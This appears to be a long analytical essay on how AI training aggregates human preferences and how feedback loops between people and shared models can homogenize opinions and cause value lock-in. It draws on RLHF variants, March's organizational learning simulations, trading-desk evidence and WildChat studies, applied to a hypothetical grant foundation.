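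The experiments by Dierking and colleagues mostly used a unanimous training signal. A staff split 28 to 12 would normally produce a mixed signal, but it would become unanimous if the foundation recorded only the majority's verdict on each comparison. A prompt might then fail to bring back the view of the 12, and the foundation would need the individual votes to retrain the model.

### Who gets a vote

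A voting rule can only combine the votes it receives. When the foundation asks its staff to compare proposals, it leaves out former officers, rejected job applicants, researchers it turns down, patients who might benefit from that research, and future staff. The current staff are the people who were attracted to the foundation, were selected by it, and stayed.

In the earlier example, 50% of the 1,000 people qualified to work at the foundation supported established teams, compared with 75% of the staff who stayed. A method that reproduced its voters' preferences exactly would give 50% or 75%, depending on which group voted. This 25-point gap is larger than the 14-point gap, from 70% to 84%, that came from halving the penalty weight.

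The two problems also compound each other. In that example, 59% of the applicants favored established teams. Training a model that started out evenly split on those preferences, with a penalty weight of 0.1, would turn that 59% into 97%. Inviting all the applicants to vote would therefore achieve little if the foundation kept the same training method.

Some absent people have a weaker claim to a vote than others. The foundation may have rejected some job applicants for poor judgment, and newcomers have an obvious interest in whether newcomers get more money. Outsiders also may not share an institution's mission, and a foundation for rare diseases need not fund common ones just because most people would prefer that. But these considerations bear on who should vote and on what, and a foundation that trains on its current members by default never discusses that question.

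A language model that imitates the missing voters may understate how much they disagree. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a test by Shi and Haupt (2026) in which models simulated the positions of 277 professional philosophers. The models produced agreement on questions where the real philosophers disagree considerably.

### Whose preferences AI developers use

AI developers face the same problem on a much larger scale. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes it in OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model learned from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI selected partly by checking how well their judgments agreed with its researchers' judgments, much as the invented foundation tests job candidates against its own ratings. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For most comparisons,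 OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment, so the data could not show where the group was split.

The researchers also influenced the result by writing the contractors' instructions. Customers supplied many of the prompts, and the first entries on the customer waiting list came from OpenAI's employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they acknowledged that no system could satisfy everyone at once.

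Developers have since put more of their choices in writing. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that sets out the values and character it wants them to have. Claude models use it to produce training examples and rank possible responses, so they now do some of the judging that contractors once did, based on a text that Anthropic's staff wrote with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and which defaults developers and users may change. OpenAI issued a version in August 2026.

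Publishing these documents lets outsiders see and criticize the intended values, which nobody could do with thousands of unpublished comparisons. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* welcomes the practice for this reason. A company can also revise a sentence more easily than replace a body of ratings, which should reduce entrenchment. But writing the values down does not remove the need for a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles, and that somebody still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

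Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from several countries rank responses to value-laden prompts, and found that their rankings mostly agreed with its Model Spec. It considered changes to the Spec based on the disagreements, adopting some and declining others.

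These exercises show that a developer can consult people outside the company at modest cost, and that doing so reveals principles its staff had left out. But the companies chose the participants, the questions and which answers to act on, so the exercises were consultations rather than elections. A thousand people is also a small sample of the more than a billion who now use AI.

### Other ways to count

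Researchers have proposed many alternatives to a single pooled reward. These alternatives have widely different effects even in the simplest case, where 28 officers favor the established team, 12 favor the newcomer and all hold their preferences equally strongly.

| Method | How often the model recommends the established team |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, even start, *b* = 0.5 | 84% |
| Preference matching | 70% |
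| Maximizing the reward of the worse-off group | 50% |
| Nash learning | 100% |
| Personalization | Depends on which officer is asking |
| A target set in advance | Close to whatever the foundation chooses |

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching as a remedy. They replace the penalty for diverging from the starting model with a bonus for spreading probability over many outputs, which removes the starting model's influence on the ideal result. The first version made one small model produce gibberish. A modified version that applies the bonus only to plausible text came 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training.

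A developer can also fit a separate reward model for each group of members with similar views. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) then trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This may protect minorities too strongly. Two groups with opposite preferences each get half the recommendations whether the smaller one has 12 members or one, so a lone officer with a grudge against a university could count for as much as 39 colleagues. The result also depends on who defines the groups. Sorensen's *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) grouped people by values inferred from their judgments, and these groups predicted people's views far better than the same number of demographic groups did. An institution that tried to protect minority views by balancing age and gender might therefore miss most of the disagreement among its staff.

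Nash learning drops the single score and searches for a policy whose outputs would at least tie in a vote against those of any other policy. Halpern and colleagues explain that it handles cycles well. If one majority prefers *A* to *B*, another prefers *B* to *C* and a third prefers *C* to *A*, it spreads its recommendations over all three options. It also has strong guarantees about average welfare. But when one option beats every other in a majority vote, the unpenalized method always recommends that option and never the one the 12 prefer.

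Siththaranjan and colleagues take a more modest approach. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each output rather than one number, and a wide range suggests that people may be judging by different standards. On data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without any labels. When the reward model favored outputs whose worst plausible score was still acceptable, it preferred harmful answers to trick prompts 13% of the time, down from 25%. The foundation could use wide ranges to decide which proposals need discussion. It should be wary of copying the cautious scoring, which would mark down any proposal that divides the staff, including the strange but careful plans that the 12 tend to defend.

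In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues against combining preferences where people can reasonably want different things. A model trained for the average user may suit nobody, whereas a personalized one can serve people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on a benchmark of personalized tasks. The argument is convincing for an assistant's tone or level of detail. It works less well for an institution's decisions, because the foundation cannot award a single grant differently for each officer. Personalized advice would leave the staff to resolve the disagreement themselves, after giving each of them a well-written case for what they already believed. That might be better than hiding the disagreement. But Gârbacea accepts that personalization brings risks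 of filter bubbles and value lock-in, and proposes to manage them by limiting how far a model may adapt.

A model can also present several views in one answer, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train for this. At the foundation, each assessment would include the best cases for and against the newcomer. Every reader would then see the arguments of the 12, even if the final recommendation always went the other way.

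Dierking and colleagues' method lets the developer decide in advance how often each perspective should appear. In theory, it changes only the balance between perspectives and keeps the best answers within each one. So far they have tested it on one small model in two settings. An advantage is that the foundation's board would have to state its choice explicitly, as a ratio such as 70/30, and defend it.

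### What no rule can add

None of these methods can preserve disagreement unless the voters disagree. If the last of the 12 has left and all 40 officers favor established teams, preference matching recommends established teams every time. Protecting the worse-off group makes no difference because there is no second group, and each officer's personalized model gives the same advice. A voting rule that did otherwise would violate a basic requirement of social choice theory, that an option everybody prefers should rank higher. The choice of rule therefore matters less as the staff's preferences converge.

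A target set in advance is a partial exception, since the board could demand a share for newcomers that no officer supports. The starting model is another, because it learned from text by a far wider range of people than the foundation's staff, and a heavy penalty for departing from it preserves some of their views. If the starting model favored established teams and newcomers equally, and the penalty weight were 2, a staff split of 36 to 4 would give established teams 75% of the recommendations instead of 90%. But the foundation would be relying on whatever mix of opinions the vendor's model contains, and the people behind those opinions would not know they had influenced its recommendations.

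## Members and a shared model learning from each other

The voting rules in the previous section treat officers' opinions as fixed, but in a feedback loop the model also changes the opinions it learns from. The organization theorist James March (1991) simulated this kind of two-way learning in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, with members learning from a shared store of beliefs while that store learned from them.

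### March's model

The simulation starts with an outside reality of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1, like the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each of the 50 members holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 about every fact, where 0 means no opinion. These beliefs start random, so the average member is right about a third of the facts, wrong about a third and undecided about the rest. The organization also has a code, its shared store of beliefs in the form of rules, procedures and norms. The code starts with no opinion on any fact.

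Two things happen in each round:

- Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability *p*.
- The code learns from the members who match reality on more facts than it does. On each fact, it may switch to the majority view within this better-informed group. If those in the group who disagree with the code outnumber those who agree with it by *k*, the code switches with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* = 0.5, a margin of one gives a 50% chance and a margin of three gives 88%.

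Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because better-informed members influence the code and others do not. If reality and the membership stay the same, the code and all 50 members end up with identical beliefs, true or false, and learning stops. Because this convergence is guaranteed, March asked how much of what the members finally agree on is true.

"Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning" (March, 1991) simulated organizations whose members learn from a shared code of beliefs while the code learns from them. The organizations learned more when their members adopted the code slowly. The code is usually more accurate than the average member, so each member gains by adopting it quickly. But the code can learn only from members who disagree with it, and fast adopters stop disagreeing before it has learned what they knew.

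March ran each setting 80 times. In *A Computational Study Explaining Processes Underlying Phase Transition* (2018), Chanda and McKelvey ran the simulation 10,000 times with *q* = 0.5. The table shows the share of facts the code had right at the end. The mixed organizations combined slow members (*p* = 0.1) with fast ones (*p* = 0.9).

| Members | Average *p* of 0.2 | Average *p* of 0.5 | Average *p* of 0.8 |
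|---|---|---|---|
| All equally fast | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Mix of fast and slow | 82% | 79% | 73% |
| Mix of fast and slow, with more wrong beliefs at the start | 17% | 22% | 35% |

A mix of slow and fast learners does better than a uniform staff with the same average learning speed. The slow learners supply most of the new knowledge, but the fast ones benefit most because they pick up each improvement sooner. March points out that individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly. At the foundation, an officer who keeps disagreeing with the model has to write justifications, and if she turns out to be right, her colleagues share the benefit.

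The last row of the table shows a case where March's advice to adopt slowly fails. Chanda and McKelvey started members with false beliefs on 43% of the facts and correct beliefs on only 28%. By the second round, the code was wrong on 84% of the facts. Almost every member was right on more facts than the code, so the code learned from poorly informed members. It was never right on more than 35% of the facts, when tossing a coin for each would have given 50%. Fast adoption worked better here because early agreement preserved some of the slow members' correct beliefs. Slow adoption therefore helps only if members don't start out sharing too many false beliefs. An institution that has attracted, hired and kept people with the same misconception may not meet that condition.

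### One correct member against a mistaken code

*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) reduces reality to a single fact, which makes the model exactly solvable. Suppose the code is wrong, only one member is right and nobody leaves.

In each round, the code learns from the correct member with probability *q*. If it does, it stays right, and everyone eventually adopts the truth. If it does not, she may adopt the code's mistake, which she does with probability *p*, and then nobody is left who knows better. If neither happens, the next round starts from the same position. The chance that everyone ends up right is therefore the chance that the code learns from her before she gives in:

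*q*/(*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)) = *q*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*)

With *q* = 0.5, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts this chance from 91% to 53%. Raising *q* to 0.9 as well restores it to 91%. Members who adopt slowly and a code that learns fast would give 99%, so fast adoption still lowers the chance, but only slightly if the code learns from dissenters equally fast.

A second correct member helps much more when adoption is slow. With *q* = 0.5, Jo's solution for two correct members gives a 98% chance if both have a *p* of 0.1, but only 55% if both have a *p* of 0.9, because both usually give in during the first round. One stubborn member and one compliant one (*p* = 0.1 and 0.9) have a 91% chance, about the same as the stubborn member would have alone. Two members with a *p* of 0.5 have a 76% chance.

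Making the code learn faster is a less reliable remedy in March's original model. When his members adopted the code quickly, organizations ended up with more knowledge if the code learned slowly. The number of facts probably explains the difference. With one fact, a member who is more accurate than the code must be right about it. With 30, she can be more accurate overall and still be wrong about a particular fact. A code that learns quickly then picks up some of her errors, and members who adopt the code quickly take on those errors before anyone corrects them.

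### Turnover and a changing reality

March also let members leave at random and replaced them with recruits whose beliefs were random. The recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. When members adopted the code slowly, turnover reduced the knowledge in the code after 20 rounds. When they adopted it quickly, moderate turnover increased that knowledge. Most of what long-serving members know is already in the code, while a recruit occasionally knows something that is not.

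Turnover matters more when reality changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each round. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of guesswork, because once all the members agreed with the code, they could no longer correct it. At that rate of change, a belief that is right when learning stops has a 68% chance of being right 25 rounds later and a 56% chance after 50. With 10% turnover in each round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

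Jo found that the best turnover rate is higher when reality changes faster. For a one-member organization with *p* = *q* = 0.5, the formula gives a best replacement rate of 14% per round if reality has a 2% chance of being redrawn at random, and 26% if that chance is 10%. These percentages don't carry over to real employers, because a round has no fixed length and the example has only one member.

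Turnover helps when recruits' beliefs differ from the code's, and March warned that it would be much less useful if recruits had beliefs closer to the code's. If every recruit shares the code's beliefs, replacing a dissenter has the same effect as converting her. Suppose the lone correct member has a 10% chance of adopting the code's belief each round and a further 10% chance of leaving. Her effective *p* is then 0.19, and the chance that everyone ends up right falls from 91% to 84%. The 40-person foundation moves in this direction when it prefers job candidates whose ratings match its model's.

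### Putting an AI model in the code's place

The foundation's model resembles March's code. Officers and the model learn from each other, and one officer's opinion can reach another through the model even if the two never speak. In this reading, *p* is how readily officers adopt the model's view, and *q* is how readily retraining changes the model when an officer disagrees.

Members may learn from the model much faster than it learns from them. Officers see the model's recommendations every day, but the foundation retrains it once a year. If an officer has a 1% chance of adopting the model's view on each of 250 working days, she has a 92% chance of adopting it by the next retraining. A handbook would probably influence her less, because it doesn't give a recommendation on each proposal as she reads it.

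The main weakness of the analogy is that March's code can identify the better-informed members. A model trained on preferences usually cannot, so it follows the more common view. This matters a great deal when a member is right but outnumbered. The next table shows the chance that everyone ends up right when the code learns in different ways. It keeps Jo's setup of one fact and a code that starts out wrong, and assumes 40 officers and *q* = 0.5.

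| What the shared model learns from | One officer right, *p* = 0.1 | One officer right, *p* = 0.9 | 12 officers right, *p* = 0.1 | 12 officers right, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-informed officers | 91% | 53% | Over 99% | 69% |
| An officer picked at random | 2% | 1% | 25% | 11% |
| The majority | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In each round, the model has probability *q* of adopting the belief of one randomly chosen officer, which roughly approximates a model that reproduces the staff's proportions. If a share *s* of the officers start out right, the chance that everyone ends up right is *qs*/(*p* + *q*). This is because *q* times the officers' accuracy plus *p* times the model's accuracy stays the same on average from round to round. That sum starts at *qs* and ends at either zero or *p* + *q*.

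A method that represents the minority fairly today can still lose the minority's view later, as people and the model influence each other. Under majority rule, the officer who is right cannot win, however long she holds out. If she has a 10% chance of giving in each round (*p* = 0.1), there is a 52% chance that she has given in after seven rounds. Encouraging staff to adopt the model slowly delays the loss, but prevents it only if the model can learn from the people who hold out.

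Following the majority helps when a lone dissenter is wrong, as many are. If the model and 39 officers are right and one officer is mistaken, majority rule ignores her mistake. Learning from better-informed officers would also ignore it, and would preserve the views of dissenters who are right, but it requires evidence about who is better informed. The foundation could give more weight to officers whose past forecasts came true, though it could check only forecasts about projects it funded.

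Nobody's values can be closer to reality in March's sense. If the foundation trains the model on its "best" officers, somebody has to choose them, and incumbents may well choose people who share their views. Members and the model would still tend to converge, as in March's model, but the view they converge on would not tend to be better than the one it replaced.

The final state of March's model resembles value lock-in because it lasts forever even when reality changes, but this permanence comes from the model's assumptions. Members never observe reality, argue with one another or think of anything new, and nobody leaves unless March adds turnover. Officers at a real foundation do all of these things. The simulation is good evidence that a shared code can homogenize beliefs and waste what dissenters know, but weak evidence that a real institution could not recover.

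### Simulations that add machine learners

March's code starts empty and learns only from members, whereas an AI system can draw on data that no member has studied. Timo Sturm and colleagues extended March's model in 2021 by adding machine-learning systems that contribute knowledge of their own. Sturm's *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (2023) summarizes the results, which mostly favor AI.

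Systems that learned well from the start reduced the organization's need for people to explore unorthodox ideas. Members could then learn at the pace they preferred, so quick adoption did less damage than in March's model. People's adjustments to the systems also mostly helped. But when a system already learned well and the people working with it were still exploring, a moderate amount of adjustment worked best, and more than that made things worse.

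Machine learning helped more the faster reality changed, because good systems quickly added knowledgeable people's beliefs to the organization's shared knowledge. According to Sturm, relying on such systems can reduce the need for drastic measures such as forced turnover. *Multi-agent modelling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid* (Xue, Zhang and Cao, 2024) adds people's trust in the machines to the simulation and finds that an appropriate level of trust also helps in turbulent conditions.

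These results count against the idea that a shared AI model must make an organization rigid. But people still had to explore when the environment was changing, and the systems needed a large investment at the start. The results also concern knowledge of an outside reality, which a system can get right or wrong. They apply fairly well to a model that predicts from completion records whether a project will finish, but offer little reassurance about a model trained on which proposals officers prefer.

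In *When Should AI Follow?*, Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) simulate a simpler case, in which a person and an AI work on a task one after the other. Each makes a series of decisions that turn out well (1) or badly (0). A new decision turns out well if the weighted average of the most recent outcomes is at least one half. The AI weights these outcomes equally, while the person gives more weight to the latest.

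Suppose the AI and the person each look back over five decisions, and the record so far is three failures followed by two successes. The AI weights the decisions equally, so its average is 2/5, and its next decision and all later ones fail. If the person's weights run from 1 for the oldest decision to 5 for the newest, their average is (4 + 5)/15, or 0.6, and their next decision and all later ones succeed. If the record is instead three successes followed by two failures, the AI keeps succeeding and the person keeps failing.

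An AI with this kind of memory therefore amplifies whatever it inherits. Sen and Jakkaraju found the best joint results when the AI followed a high-performing person. After a low-performing person, an AI that chose at random did slightly better than one that remembered the past. By this reasoning, a foundation with poor judgment might gain more from an AI that searches widely than from one that carefully builds on the foundation's record.

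However, the amplification comes directly from the averaging rule, and Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that real AI systems do not update this way. Influence in their model also runs only from the person to the AI.

Their empirical test provides modest support for having the expert go first. They fitted statistical models to 16,930 corporate mergers and acquisitions from 2008 to 2013, then predicted how share prices would react to another 16,930 from 2014 to 2020. In one arrangement, an expert chose the variables and a machine refined the model. In another, the machine first searched all the variables and their pairwise combinations. Nine of the ten expert-first models predicted better than the machine-first one, but only three of the ten comparisons were statistically significant. On average, the expert-first models did 0.17% worse than predicting the past average every time, and the machine-first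 model did 0.19% worse. Because this gap is so small and both methods did worse than a simple average, the results are a poor basis for deciding whether the expert or the machine should go first.

### A trading desk where people and a model learned from each other

Evidence from real organizations is scarcer. *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Koppe and colleagues, 2021) studies a desk at the asset manager Allianz Global Investors that trades futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date). For each order, a trader picks one of many ready-made programs to carry it out. A machine-learning system also picked programs for orders, and it learned from the traders' trades as well as its own. From February 19, 2021, the traders could also see its advice.

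The study ranked 3,797 trades by people and the system together and found significantly better results in the 40 business days with advice than in the period before. The improvement was small, since the study's figures imply that a trade from the later period had about a 53% chance of beating one from the earlier period. The study had no comparison desk, so market changes could explain some of the improvement. One of the researchers worked at the firm as a trader and helped introduce the system.

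The system learned from what had worked, even when most traders had done something else, so it came much closer to March's code than a model trained on preferences would. In routine conditions, it often recommended one program, but traders chose others 65% of the time. After retraining on their trades, the system recommended that program even more often, because the program had produced better results. In other conditions, the system learned from the traders' experiments, replacing its most common recommendation and adding programs it had not suggested before.

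It could do this because the desk compares the price of every trade with a benchmark soon after the trade, using the same standard for people and machine. The traders' bonuses depend on their performance, so they have reason to depart from the advice when they think they can do better. The foundation has neither advantage, because its results take years to arrive and an officer who overrules the model gets extra paperwork.

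Sturm sees a longer-term danger even on a desk like this one. People and the system help each other because they approach the same problem differently, but they are likely to become more alike as each adopts some of the other's methods. He suggests giving them different information and incentives, and not training systems to imitate experts completely. Forty business days were too few to show whether the traders and the system were already becoming more alike.

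## Retraining on people the system has already influenced

On the trading desk, market prices could correct the traders and the system when both were wrong. The 40-person foundation waits years for its results, and in the meantime it retrains its model on its officers' ratings. If the model has influenced those ratings, it is partly learning from its own earlier output.

Suppose an officer starts from even odds, reads a newcomer's proposal and concludes that the project has a 60% chance of failing. The model, which was trained on her past ratings, gives the same figure. If she treats that figure as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds of 3 to 2 by another 3 to 2 and gets 9 to 4, or 69%. But the model's figure comes from her own past judgments, so she has counted her opinion twice. The technical team then makes a similar mistake by retraining the model on her 69% as if the model hadn't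 influenced it. If she consults the retrained model, she reaches 84%, and another round takes her to 96%, although nobody has learned anything new about the project.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this loop from model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text gradually lose information about the original human data. Paying people for new data can limit model collapse, but it does not help here if AI has already influenced the people who supply it. At the foundation, only files that predate the model's use are free of its influence, and they become more outdated every year.

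### When echoes outweigh evidence

Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this double counting. A group of *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate the same number, such as the percentage of newcomers' projects that finish. In each round, every member makes a new measurement with some random error. Each member's private belief is the average of their own measurements, and their aggregate belief combines that average with what they hear from others. The people hear only from the AI, which hears from all of them.

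The more precise a belief is, the more it counts, where precision is one divided by the variance. Listeners also discount what they hear. The AI multiplies the precision of each person's belief by a trust weight λ₁, and each person multiplies the precision of the AI's belief by λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's precision at face value, and a weight of 0.2 means counting a fifth of it. The aggregate beliefs therefore have these precisions:

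AI's precision = precision of its own evidence + λ₁ × sum of the people's precisions

person's precision = precision of their own evidence + λ₂ × AI's precision

One officer's measurement reaches the AI with weight λ₁ and then returns to each of the *N* − 1 people with weight λ₁λ₂. Added up over the whole staff, a round trip multiplies its weight by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

With 40 staff and a mutual trust of 0.15, this product is 0.9. Each echo is weaker than the last, and the tenth has about a third of the original weight. With a mutual trust of 0.2, the product is 1.6, and the tenth echo has about 110 times the original weight. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the growing echoes outweigh them and the earliest evidence determines what the group believes.

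Under the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, applied to this case, the aggregate beliefs are certain to converge on the truth if the product is 1 or less, and have zero probability of doing so if it is above 1. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private belief, but that cannot be right, because the proof concerns the aggregate belief, and a person's average of their own measurements approaches the truth whatever the AI does.

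However, the theorem does not give the size of the error, and any belief that is not exactly right counts as false. Suppose each measurement is typically off by 10 points, the 40 officers' errors are unrelated, and the AI makes no measurements of its own. At a mutual trust of 0.2, the group's permanent error would typically be only about half a point. An officer working alone would need about 340 measurements to do as well. If the officers' errors in each round had a correlation of 0.5, the permanent error would be about 2.5 points.

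The damage would be greater if newcomers' true completion rate changed. At this level of trust, each round of measurements counts about half as much as the one three rounds earlier. If the rate rose after 30 rounds, the officers' aggregate beliefs would barely move, however much evidence they collected afterwards, so lock-in can occur even when the original error was small.

### Discounting, several AIs and questions of value

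The threshold depends heavily on how the AI adds up opinions. With a trust weight λ₁ of 0.2, it counts the opinions of 40 officers as eight people's worth of evidence. If the technical team made the AI count those opinions as one person's worth, λ₁ would be 1/40, and the product would exceed 1 only if the officers trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves.

Officers could also learn to discount the model. If its trust in them stayed at 0.2, they would have to lower their trust in it from 0.2 to 0.125. Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that changes slowly, but only if the product stays above 1, so it does not cover a staff that learns to discount the model this much. They also point to human fact-checking, and to abilities that an AI acquires without learning from people, as forces against lock-in.

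Giving every officer a personal model would make the lock-in threshold much harder to cross. The product of the two trust weights must exceed 1 with one person and one AI, but only 0.025 when 40 people share a model. Personalization would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, as Qiu and colleagues object, but by their formula a small one locks in only at a very high level of trust.

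*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how the number of AIs and the speed of retraining affect people's opinions. In its model, people receive evidence only at the start, then repeatedly average their opinions with the AI's output and the opinions of people they talk to. The AI's output mixes its previous output with people's latest opinions, which get more weight when retraining is faster. The best possible result is a consensus equal to the simple average of everyone's original evidence.

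People in this model talk mostly to their own side, which gives the majority too much influence. At the foundation, the 28 people in the majority would have 70% of the influence over the eventual consensus if everyone mixed freely, and close to 84% if the two sides hardly spoke. An AI that both sides rely on equally therefore always makes matters worse if it puts more than 84% of its training weight on the majority's opinions. Giving the minority extra weight does not reliably correct this. In the case Acemoglu and colleagues analyze, where people rely on the AI only a little, it helps when separation between the sides is moderate and hurts when it is low or high.

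Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would beat having no AI across a range of conditions, since nobody knows exactly how divided a real group is. Such weights exist if the AI retrains slowly enough, but essentially none do if it retrains too fast, because the AI keeps feeding people's current distortions back to them. For a split of 28 to 12, the range in the proof has to include offices where people are more than 46 times as likely to connect with their own side as with the other. Few 40-person foundations are that divided. The paper describes this condition as sufficient rather than necessary, so the result may also hold in milder cases.

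In a version of the model where each group has first-hand knowledge of a different topic, giving each topic its own AI improved learning on every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing those AIs with a single global one made learning worse on at least one topic. The advantage came from training each AI only on the people who knew its topic, so a foundation that bought two AIs and trained both on the same files would not get this benefit.

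Both papers also assume a true answer exists. Whether a newcomer deserves a chance is not a quantity officers can measure, so they cannot converge on a wrong estimate of it in the theorem's sense. Double counting can still make them more confident in what they already think. An officer who favors established teams may take the model's agreement as a sign that other thoughtful people share her values, even though the model learned those values from her and 27 colleagues.

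### One hundred simulated people

To study opinions as well as numbers, Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, played 100 people. Each held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The same model also played an "authority" that formed its view from the group's opinions. In each round, every simulated person consulted the authority and then updated their own opinion.

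Opinions converged on all four questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the ends are the two extreme positions, the groups finished near 0.1 or 0.9, a pattern that held across eight runs. One question was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she did not retire after her second cancer diagnosis. The group started divided, with an average near 0.5, and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

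The published transcripts include a clear case of double counting. One simulated person believed that Ginsburg's not retiring had been a selfish choice, and the authority repeated this belief back word for word. The person treated the repetition as "the authority's confirmation" and moved to the stronger claim that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

But the instructions made convergence likely. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise and that they were keen to update their views. The instructions also required an unambiguous stance and ruled out calling the question complex, which may explain why the groups ended up near the extremes. Nobody received new evidence or talked to anyone but the authority. The simulation demonstrates homogenization among very compliant agents, but it does not test entrenchment, because Qiu and colleagues did not present the converged groups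 with good counterarguments to see whether they would change their minds.

### A year of chatbot conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to record what they wrote. The version they used contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users from about a year in 2023 and 2024. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use.

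They then used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighboring branches. A set of concepts is diverse if two drawn at random tend to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

The simplest prediction was that what users wrote would become less diverse over time. On the value-laden concepts, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell for both. With a second measure of distance in the tree, diversity on the value-laden concepts also fell for GPT-3.5.

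A more specific prediction was that diversity would turn downward whenever OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer human data. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change of slope on the day of a switch suggests that the switch mattered. On the main measure, the trend turned down at all three switches for which there were data. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways, including what it refuses to discuss and how well it performs certain tasks, and any of these could change what people ask about. The downturns are therefore weak evidence that retraining on influenced users caused them, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain of the cause.

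They also followed the most active 1% of users, accounting for each user's identity, language, the passage of time and other factors. All six estimates of the effect of version changes on diversity were negative, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The estimate on the main measure had a p-value of 0.07. A strict correction for running six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. Because the six analyses use overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

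Even a firm result would be weak evidence about an institution, because these people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They did not share an employer, nobody hired them for agreeing with the model, and they could stop using it at any time.

### Later work on the same data

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests. Regular users settled into two to four ways of phrasing within about five conversations, though the range of their tasks kept growing. Each user's phrasing became more like their own earlier phrasing, but not more like other users'. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again.

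This last finding points in the opposite direction from the downturns but does not directly contradict them. Phrasing is not the same as values, and these users chose to try a different model, whereas people may not notice when a company updates the version they already use.

A more serious problem is that Qiu and colleagues assumed WildChat was roughly representative of how people use GPT models in general, which now looks doubtful. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations that about 12,000 users had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's most active ones.

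On Copilot, behavior changed about three times as much across the population as within individual users' histories, because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Diversity in WildChat could likewise have fallen because different people joined, even if nobody changed their mind. The estimates for individual users are the best check on this explanation, but they are also the weakest part of the evidence.

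Hicke and Tomlinson did find some narrowing within individuals. Copilot users pursued 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject over time, but the range widened among WildChat's less active users. Neither of these later studies measured value-laden concepts, so they test claims related to the lock-in hypothesis but not its main result, which still seems to lack a direct replication.

### Changing an answer and changing a mind

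The link from AI to people has stronger support, because researchers can test it with randomized experiments. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They started with a slight bias, which disappeared with practice. The researchers then showed them a biased AI's answers over 300 trials and let them revise their own. People changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed. Interacting with the AI made their judgments more biased.

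Suppose the foundation's officers behave the same way and the model always recommends the established team in close contests. Without its recommendation, they would choose the newcomer 30% of the time. If they switch in a third of those cases, the newcomer's share of the recorded ratings falls to 20%. The technical team would see the majority for established teams rise from 70% to 80% and might conclude that the staff had confirmed the model's judgment.

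What happens next depends on whether the officers have changed their minds or merely their answers.

| Ratings from | Newcomer's share if officers defer but keep their own views | Newcomer's share if officers adopt the view they deferred to |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 30% | 30% |
| First year | 20% | 20% |
| Second year | 20% | 13% |
| Third year | 20% | 9% |

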